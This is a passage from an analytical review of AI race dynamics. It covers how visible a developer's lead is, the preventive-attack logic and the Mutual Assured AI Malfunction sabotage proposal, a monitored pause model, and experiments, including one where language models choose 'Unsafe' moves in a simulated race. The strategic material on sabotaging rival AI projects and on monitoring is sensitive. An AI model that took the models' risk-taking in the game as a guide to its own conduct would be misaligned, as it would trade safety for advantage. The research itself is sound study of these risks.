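The cause is uncertain. AI systems that help with research may have contributed, but *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its model of about March 2026 in similar terms. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change may come partly from how OpenAI measured the loss.

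Capability indexes do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the discrepancy may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

If gw is right, rivals would have had trouble seeing the jump coming. Mowshowitz reads the figures as showing that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 was almost three years older. A competitor that had known this in 2025 might have concluded that OpenAI was stuck when, by gw's account, the company had been accumulating improvements it could not yet use.

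### Reasons to hide or exaggerate a position

Companies have a reason to hide how they got ahead, which can make it harder to verify how far ahead they are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

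A company may also want to look stronger than it is, to attract customers, investors and staff or to discourage a rival. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 model with a high position on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had earned this position with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it released. LMArena said afterward that Meta should have made this clearer.

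Governments and companies can have political reasons to favor one estimate over another. A Chinese developer looking for foreign customers benefits if its models seem as good as American ones. An American company that opposes regulation also benefits if China seems close, because it can argue that any delay would end the country's lead.

Errors in measuring a lead can also be unintentional. METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticized the sample size, framing and question wording of a survey about model use that formed part of Anthropic's evidence. In November, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research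 right now*, judged from METR's public report that the company had already crossed that threshold. If a company and an informed outsider can disagree about this, a competitor with less information can hardly be sure how fast the company is progressing.

### How much of the margin is observable

The lead between the top American developers in 2026 is too small and uncertain to make rivals quit the way a small lead does in the 1983 patent-race model. That result requires both firms to know which of them is ahead. If each company believes it is ahead, or that its next model will put it ahead, neither has a reason to quit.

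Uncertainty may have a benefit, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model a capable leader in a close race gives up less safety when it cannot see how close its rival is. But AI developers have a rough and slightly outdated idea of the gap, because each knows its own unreleased systems and can test its rivals' released ones. A company that sees a rival's impressive release may also assume that the rival has something much better in reserve, and hurry as a result.

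Larger leads are easier to see. A company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power can be fairly sure it is behind, whatever the benchmarks show. A visible lead is therefore more likely to discourage distant competitors than the close rivals who put the most pressure on the leader.

For some decisions, the size of the gap matters less than what the laggard's system can do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard gambles only if its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning. Epoch's researchers tested the ability of GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to hack software. Without human help, it wrote working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A leader can run such tests on any model with public weights and learn whether a laggard has become dangerous without knowing how many months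 behind it is.

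## When the rival attacks or sabotages instead of yielding

A laggard that cannot catch up and does not want to gamble on an unsafe system may try to stop the leader instead. In a preventive attack, a state uses force or sabotage now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. These attacks range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. A visible lead can provoke one because the laggard sees that its position is getting worse while it still has time to act.

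### A promise the leader cannot make

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could avoid the destruction of war by agreeing on its likely outcome in advance. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A declining state might accept peace in return for a promise of fair treatment later. But once its rival has grown stronger, nothing stops the rival from breaking the promise and demanding more. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can, even though both sides would have preferred the deal. Robert Powell generalized the argument in 2006, showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by a large amount in a short time.

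An AI leader would find such a promise especially hard to make. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterward, when other countries could no longer pressure it. One possible remedy is to build AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any successor that lacks this rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept this constraint, and China would also need a way to verify that it had.

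A simple version of the argument shows when an attack pays. Let everything that the two states dispute, now and in the future, be worth 100. Let *W* be what the laggard could expect from a war, after subtracting its cost. If the laggard waits a year, the most the leader can do is let it have everything for that year, which is a fraction *v* of the total. After that, the leader will offer only enough to keep the laggard from fighting, which is the value of *W* at that time. The laggard therefore attacks if

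*W* now > 100*v* + (1 − *v*) × *W* next year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a war the laggard would win half of the 100 in dispute but suffer losses of 20, so *W* is now 30. If both states discount the future at 10 percent a year, the coming year accounts for about 9 of the 100.

| What the laggard expects | *W* next year | The most that waiting can bring | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
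| A small shift | 25 | 32 | No |
| A large shift within a year | 5 | 14 | Yes |
| The same large shift, spread over five years | 25 | 32 | No |
| A 10% chance of the large shift | 27.5 | 34 | No |
| A 50% chance of the large shift | 17.5 | 25 | Yes |

In this example, the laggard gains by attacking if *W* will fall by more than 7 points within a year. A decline of 5 points a year does not lead to war, even if *W* eventually falls just as far, because the leader can compensate the laggard each year. Uncertainty offers less protection, since a 28 percent chance of the large shift is enough to make an attack worthwhile. Uncertainty protects more if the laggard expects to learn whether the shift is coming before it is too late to attack.

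These thresholds are higher than they would be in practice, because no real leader would hand over everything for a year. If the leader gave up half as much, an expected fall of 2 points would be enough to make the laggard attack. A more damaging war would raise the thresholds. If the damage to the laggard were 50, it would have nothing to gain from attacking, however bad its prospects.

A state usually loses less by sabotage than by war, but sabotage usually only delays its rival. If the laggard now receives 30 percent of the benefits and would receive 5 percent after the shift in power, delaying the shift by a year is worth about 2 to it on the same scale. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if the laggard expected to lose less than that by attempting it. But when a state would lose very little by attacking, it may try even if the attack will probably fail, as RAND's Karl Mueller notes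 in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

By this reasoning, the laggard has little reason to attack if the lead is narrow and likely to stay narrow. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, also of IAPS, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country whose AI systems did AI research without human help could still leap ahead. A laggard that expects this may fear a lead of a few months as much as one of several years.

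### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a proposal on this danger. They expect powerful states to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival reach superintelligence alone. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try to get there alone. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

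Under MAIM, the leader holds back because pulling further ahead would provoke an attack, whereas in the patent-race models a lead makes the laggard hold back. The proposal applies whichever country leads. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the idea to a general audience, describes a scenario in which China is ahead and raises the question of how the United States might respond.

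Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas under MAD it retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this disruption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They say MAIM is meant to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

States already have reasons to spy on and disrupt each other's projects, and MAIM's supporters think they would do so even without the proposal. The proposal adds that states should discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, begin with mild measures and escalate gradually, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

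### What the threat requires

A state that wants to stop a rival's project must first be able to see it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) warns that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early.

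Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. That is a fair point about the source of the danger, but it does not make the threat effective before inspections are in place, since a state that misjudges a rival's progress may still attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

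The attacker must also be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because the largest data centers are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a narrow range of suitable security, strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project.

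That range may narrow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which would leave only the threat of missile strikes and make deterrence dangerously unstable.

Even an effective attack may not deter the leader because, as Rehman and colleagues point out, a state that halts its program loses much the same thing as a state whose program is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 10, halting is worth 0, and sabotage stops the project nine times in ten. Continuing is then worth 1 on average, so the leader continues. If successful sabotage also did other damage worth 2, continuing would be worth −0.8 on average, and the leader would stop.

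David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM*, which finds that the proposal does not meet standard conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because that state would be slowed by having to spend heavily on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They thus defend the threat as a way to slow a leader, but concede that it might not stop one. The threat would deter more reliably if the laggard offered to stop too, because a leader that halted its program would then gain some safety in return.

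The third requirement is a red line that both sides recognize. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that under mutual assured destruction, the line is a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. AI progress is more gradual, and Delaney adds that a leader could expand its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line. Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take months to years by most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. They also argue that a vague line can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how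 destructive it would have to be.

A line based on autonomous research may be hard to apply, since even Anthropic and an informed outsider disagreed in 2026 about how fast the company was progressing.

Finally, the attack must not lead to a wider war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, and that gradual escalation would give both sides time to negotiate. Delaney agrees that mild early attacks could show how serious the attacker is, but notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the military. The victim might therefore see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

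Wildeford and Delaney object that a state might not know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unimportant, because the risk of sabotage discourages a leader whoever carries it out. But Mueller argues that a leader needs to know whom to punish if it wants to deter sabotage by threatening retaliation. Covert sabotage is therefore less likely to start a war, but also harder to prevent.

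### A pause with a time limit

The AI Futures Project's 2026 Plan A relies on inspection instead. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In 2035 they pause development at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they resume. During the pause, both countries declare their computing power, train models only in audited data centers and make their research transparent.

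Gan asks whether each side would have time to respond if the other cheated on a pause in AI development. In Gan's model, a country responds by restarting its own development rather than by attacking. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumes development, the faster it advances and the less time it needs to close the unchanged gap in capability.

In Gan's main example, the laggard is six months behind when the pause begins, and 81 percent of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This knowledge runs out as the laggard gets closer, so catching up with a leader that has stopped takes 12 months instead of 6. Computing power doubles every six months, so catching up takes only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two years.

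Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other fails to notice in time. If the other does notice, it resumes development, and both race and get 1 each. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of detection in time is at least 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5.

If monitoring would detect cheating at a rate of *m* per month, the chance of detection within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Reaching 32 percent requires

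*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*.

Halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than 1.5, the amount it gains from a pause instead of a race.

| Months into the pause | Months the laggard needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
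| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The pause stops benefiting the countries after 18.9 months, when the laggard needs less than 6.89 months to catch up. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would rather race than pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last at least until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36 months Gan considers. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin. A two-month delay in restarting would bring the limit forward to month 10.9, as would computing power that doubled every three months instead of six.

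A larger lead in computing power gives the leader more time to respond. If the laggard were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for a pause at the original monitoring cost. But a leader's advantage can also make cheating more attractive to the laggard, which then gains less from keeping to the pause and more from escaping it. If both countries expect the leader to win 60 percent rather than 50 percent of the control at stake in an open race, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

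Gan also finds that both countries can extend the pause until month 25.5 if they commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because this makes cooperation more valuable.

The dates come from invented payoffs and are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last. The argument depends more on the model's assumption that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. In the main example, a leader that never noticed the cheating would lose its lead but still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it restarts on schedule and progresses much faster. If only finishing first mattered, the laggard would gain little by cheating.

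The other assumption is that governments will accept a 68 percent chance that cheating would succeed, as long as the cheater wouldn't gain on average. A government that would accept only a 10 percent chance would need about six times as much monitoring, which neither country in the example would pay for even at the start.

The leader's threat to restart must also be credible. Gan's payoffs assume that a race is fairly survivable. But in the underlying scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the laggard cheat than race. The danger is low enough for the leader to carry out its threat only after about six months of safety research. With those risks, the pause is stable only from about month 6 to month 10.

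Growing computing power should also make MAIM harder to maintain, because a secret project would need less time, leaving a rival less time to check a suspicion before deciding whether to attack. Limiting new chips during a pause would slow this growth, but neither side could then resume as quickly if the other cheated.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify a preventive attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country with well-protected nuclear weapons would remain dangerous to invade even if its rival had far better AI. To disarm it, the rival would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. Even a perfect missile defense would not be enough, because there are other ways to deliver a bomb.

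Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries but whose nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. In the inequality above, nuclear weapons limit how far the laggard's position can fall. They also make an attack on a nuclear-armed leader extremely dangerous for the attacker.

Leaders may not see it this way, and Mueller argues that their beliefs matter more than the facts. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has the same motive to attack whether or not it is right. Still, Mueller thinks China might hold back. It might prefer to follow closely behind the United States and use the technology more effectively, in which case an attack would destroy research it hoped to copy. He also assumed in 2025 that general human-level AI would not appear before the 2030s and would take years to spread through economies and armed forces. A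 slow shift would leave more time for bargaining, but the faster progress of 2026 makes his assumption less secure.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a determined program. It is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

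The same paper questions a common argument for building a long lead, that the leader can later use part of it to work on safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States do this. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the lead was growing. If China expected the leader to slow down and share control, it would have less reason to attack, but the leader would again have to make its promise believable.

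Delaney puts numbers on the steps of the argument, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Probability if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks, delaying American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives a 25 percent chance that MAIM works roughly as its supporters predict. They also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's estimates, and Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

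Delaney counts any attack that causes a six-month delay, from cyberattacks upward, and considers the most destructive kinds much less likely. Fearon's argument also applies mainly to open war, so limited, deniable sabotage seems considerably more likely than a missile strike. Sabotage is cheaper, states already conduct cyberattacks against each other, and the attacker doesn't need to be certain it is about to lose everything.

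### Making an attack less attractive

According to Mueller, a leader has three kinds of options. It can protect its program so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the laggard and reward it for holding back. Protection is expensive, may slow research, and does little good if the attacker can find a weak point elsewhere. To reassure the laggard, the leader might be open about its program or offer a share in its technology.

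Protecting AI projects from sabotage conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM might build data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. People who would rather see the United States race ahead might instead harden its data centers and commit the country to severe retaliation.

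RAND researchers have since looked for ways to avoid relying on threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival would gain little from one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience alone doesn't solve the commitment problem, because a laggard that can no longer stop the leader by limited means still fears what the leader will do once it has won. The laggard might then give up, or it might consider a larger attack before the protection is complete.

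## What experiments and past contests show

Researchers can't rerun the AI race with a smaller lead, so the evidence for and against these models comes from games played for small sums, from contests in sport, data science and biology, and from the nuclear races of the 1940s. Most of it concerns effort, risk or haste in general. Very few experiments have asked people to choose between moving fast and staying safe, which is the central choice in the AI models.

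### A race played for money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an experiment to find out how careful rivals are in an AI race. Their paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, cites as one precedent Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), which tested how hard people work in a repeated patent race with uncertain progress. Harris and Vickers had modelled that kind of race in 1987, under the same title.

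In one experiment, people were paired online, and each acted for a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in each round. Both players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

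Only the winner, or each player in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

The table shows what the players could expect, in points, if a race lasted nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One makes a single Unsafe move, the other none | Both always Unsafe |
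|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 and 9 | 61 each |
| 60% | 59 each | 103 and 9 | 27 each |
| 90% | 59 each | 99 and 9 | 7 each |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a careful rival, much as the slightly less careful of two equal teams wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the rival can see the move and respond with one Unsafe move of their own. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, this lets the rival catch up and raises their expected score from 9 points to 54.

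The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by having them choose between gambles, to predict their moves, but it did not.

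In the 10 percent version, which was added later, the Unsafe rate was 64 percent. The difference between the versions is statistically significant, but they ran months apart and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

The failed prediction about risk is a problem for models in which greater danger makes rivals more careful. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cut the value of mutual recklessness from 27 points to 7, and players hardly reacted. However, a player's setback in this game did not harm the rival, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a disaster that would hit both sides.

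### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players copied each other. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607, *p* = 0.002).

The effect of position depended on the previous round. When both players had played safely, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe (−0.296 per step, *p* = 0.048). Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves tended to be more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. The next table converts the coefficients into changes in the odds.

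| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player Unsafe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Falling behind was therefore associated with more Unsafe play only among players whose own last move had been Safe. When the analysis estimates a single effect of position across all four situations, that effect is close to zero, and if anything the players who were ahead took more risk. This may be partly because people who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead.

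The evidence for the finding about position is weak. Its *p*-value is 0.048 in an analysis that nobody planned in advance, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. The response to the rival is better supported, because it appears in every version of the main analysis. But the effect is less than half as large (0.282, *p* = 0.057) in the form of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. They also warn that each move depends on the whole history of a race, so none of these figures isolates cause and effect.

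With those reservations, the experiment supports models such as Fudenberg and Koh's, in which rivals observe and respond to each other, over models in which each side chooses once. It only slightly supports the idea that laggards gamble. Players who copied an Unsafe move were not necessarily afraid or fond of risk, since copying was usually the profitable reply.

### Language models in the same race

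For *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it most often, 83 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time.

GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54 percent, was the closest to that of people, but the model played differently from them. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. Other models varied much less than people did, and all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns.

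Some models responded to the danger far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 54 percent of the time when the maximum was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on almost every move at 10 percent and on almost none at 90. Its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it also rarely chose Unsafe at 60 percent. This pattern fits the payoffs in the first table, where two reckless players do better than two careful ones only at the lowest level of risk.

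A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and the rival's last move hardly mattered.

In races among three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last, as predicted by theories that competitors take more risks when they are behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the same mechanical effect as in the human data.

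Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious type to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But people's own taste for risk made no measurable difference to their play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions that required updating the state of the race after a move. The results are useful mainly as a warning to anyone who wants to simulate AI races with language models, and they are poor evidence of how the people who run AI companies would behave.

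### Gambling and quitting in public contests

Professional contests have higher stakes than a £2 prize, and some publish the standings as they go. In weightlifting, athletes must also announce how much they will try to lift, so observers can see how much risk each one takes. Genakos and Pagliero used these announcements to study risk-taking by 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

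Each athlete has six attempts, and only successful lifts count. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different ranks within the same competition. Athletes in sixth place announced weights at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than they did in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. With a simpler method, the difference was about 0.9 kilograms. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and athletes below seventeenth place took no more risk than leaders.

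The distance to the nearest rivals also mattered. Athletes added 1.2 kilograms when the competitor above them was close and the one below was far behind, and subtracted 1.2 kilograms when the one above was far ahead and the one below was close. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024), a later study of bench-press contests, finds that pressure from below also makes athletes attempt heavier weights, and that they succeed less often when trying to overtake someone.

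The rise and fall of risk with rank resembles the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard gambles when it is close enough to have a chance and otherwise waits. But the gambles were small. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so an athlete in sixth place accepted roughly 2 points more risk of failure than a leader. A failed lift also doesn't hurt anyone else's result. The study therefore supports the predicted pattern but can't show how much risk a laggard would take if the rest of the world shared the harm.

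At a given weight, athletes were also at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed when they were first than when they were sixth. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to psychological pressure, partly because failures were more common at more prestigious competitions. The race models leave out this effect, since in them a leader carries out its plans as well as anyone else.

Weightlifters rarely quit halfway, so studying who gives up requires a different kind of contest. Kaggle is a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data, and a public leaderboard shows every team's best score. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests, which averaged 894 teams and $30,000 in prizes.

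About 6 percent of all submissions were a team's last. The chance that a submission was a team's last rose by 2.8 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the team trailed the best score, so teams that fell behind were more likely to give up. But among teams with scores in the top quarter, trailing made almost no difference.

The same split appeared when a competitor suddenly raised the best score. Submissions from most teams fell by about 4 percent, while those from teams that finished in the top ten rose by about 5 percent. The size of this difference is uncertain because Lemus and Marshall grouped teams by their final results, and a team that responded to the jump by working harder was more likely to finish in the top ten.

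These findings contradict the extreme version of the patent-race theory, in which even the smallest lead makes a rival quit. They fit Harris and Vickers's later model better, in which close rivals keep working and the one behind grows more discouraged as the gap widens.

Using a model fitted to the contests, Lemus and Marshall also estimated that showing teams the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent. The extra work came from stronger teams, and the effect was larger where strong teams' scores varied more and the lead changed hands more often. This matches the idea of decisiveness, since being behind is less discouraging when luck can reverse it.

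To check the result, they ran 44 small contests for 220 students, with $50 gift cards as prizes, and randomly chose half the contests to have a leaderboard. Those with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions each, compared with about 8 for those without. Part of this difference may be due to feedback rather than rivalry, because students in the contests without a leaderboard weren't told how well they had done and so had less reason to try again.

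If AI developers behave like Kaggle teams, a public ranking of their systems would discourage the weaker developers and push the strongest to work harder. That would be good for progress, but it would not slow the companies most able to build dangerous systems. Kaggle teams can't gain speed by giving up safety, so we can't tell from the contests whether AI developers would do so when pushed to work harder.

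### Haste and quality in science

Biologists who work out the structure of proteins face something closer to that choice. A team that keeps refining its work will produce a more accurate structure, but another team may publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied this trade-off using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes objective measures of each structure's quality.

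Hill and Stein's model predicts that the most promising projects will suffer most from haste, because they attract the most competitors. In the archive, structures with greater scientific potential did draw more competition, and they were completed faster and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures would have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

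The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. Important structures may be harder to get right, but if that were the whole explanation, these scientists' work should have suffered just as much.

The scientists rushed even though losing was far from disastrous. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) that teams beaten to publication by a rival were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish their own work. A reward for second place can keep a trailing competitor in a patent race, but the evidence from biology suggests that it may do little to make competitors more careful.

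This is some of the best evidence that competition lowers quality, and it supports models like the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which adding competitors increases speed and reduces safety. But it provides little evidence about leads, because Hill and Stein compare projects with more and less competition. Their results don't show whether a team that knew it was well ahead would have taken more care. Also, later researchers can correct an inaccurate structure.

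### A race against a rival that had stopped

The Manhattan Project began with the fear that Germany was ahead. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Many of the project's physicists had fled Nazi Europe and knew how good their former colleagues were.

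Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 the German army gave up control of the research after concluding that it would not produce a weapon in time for the war, and the project stayed small. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies found convincing evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb only in November 1944, when an American intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg.

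For more than two years, the United States was racing against a country that had largely stopped. *Racing to Ruin* describes how a party can keep racing because it can't tell whether its rival has quit. Fear of losing the race also affected safety. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports field in the middle of Chicago, because a labor dispute had delayed the building intended for it outside the city. The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Fermi's calculations were right and nothing went wrong, but a team that knew it was years ahead could easily have waited for the building.

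However, the model fails to predict what happened when the news arrived. In *Racing to Ruin*, the second party stops as soon as it learns that the first has stopped. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project in late 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

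The American government also saw little danger to itself in continuing, whereas firms in the model stop because the technology might destroy them. The case is therefore a better test of how late news affects the decision than of how a shared danger does. It suggests that proof of a large lead may come too late to slow a project that is already years under way.

### A laggard that kept going

After August 1945, the Soviet Union knew it was behind. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Although the country was in ruins and the United States already had a working weapon, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949.

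This does not contradict the patent-race theory, in which a laggard with a much smaller handicap gives up, because the conditions for that result did not hold. The firm that finishes second in a patent race gains little, whereas the second country to get the bomb gains protection from the first. Following was also easier than leading, because spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the American design. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

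The American success removed another obstacle for rivals by showing that an atomic bomb could be built. In the model by Bimpikis and colleagues, a leader's success likewise shows everyone else that the goal can be reached. The US government went further and published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, within days of Hiroshima.

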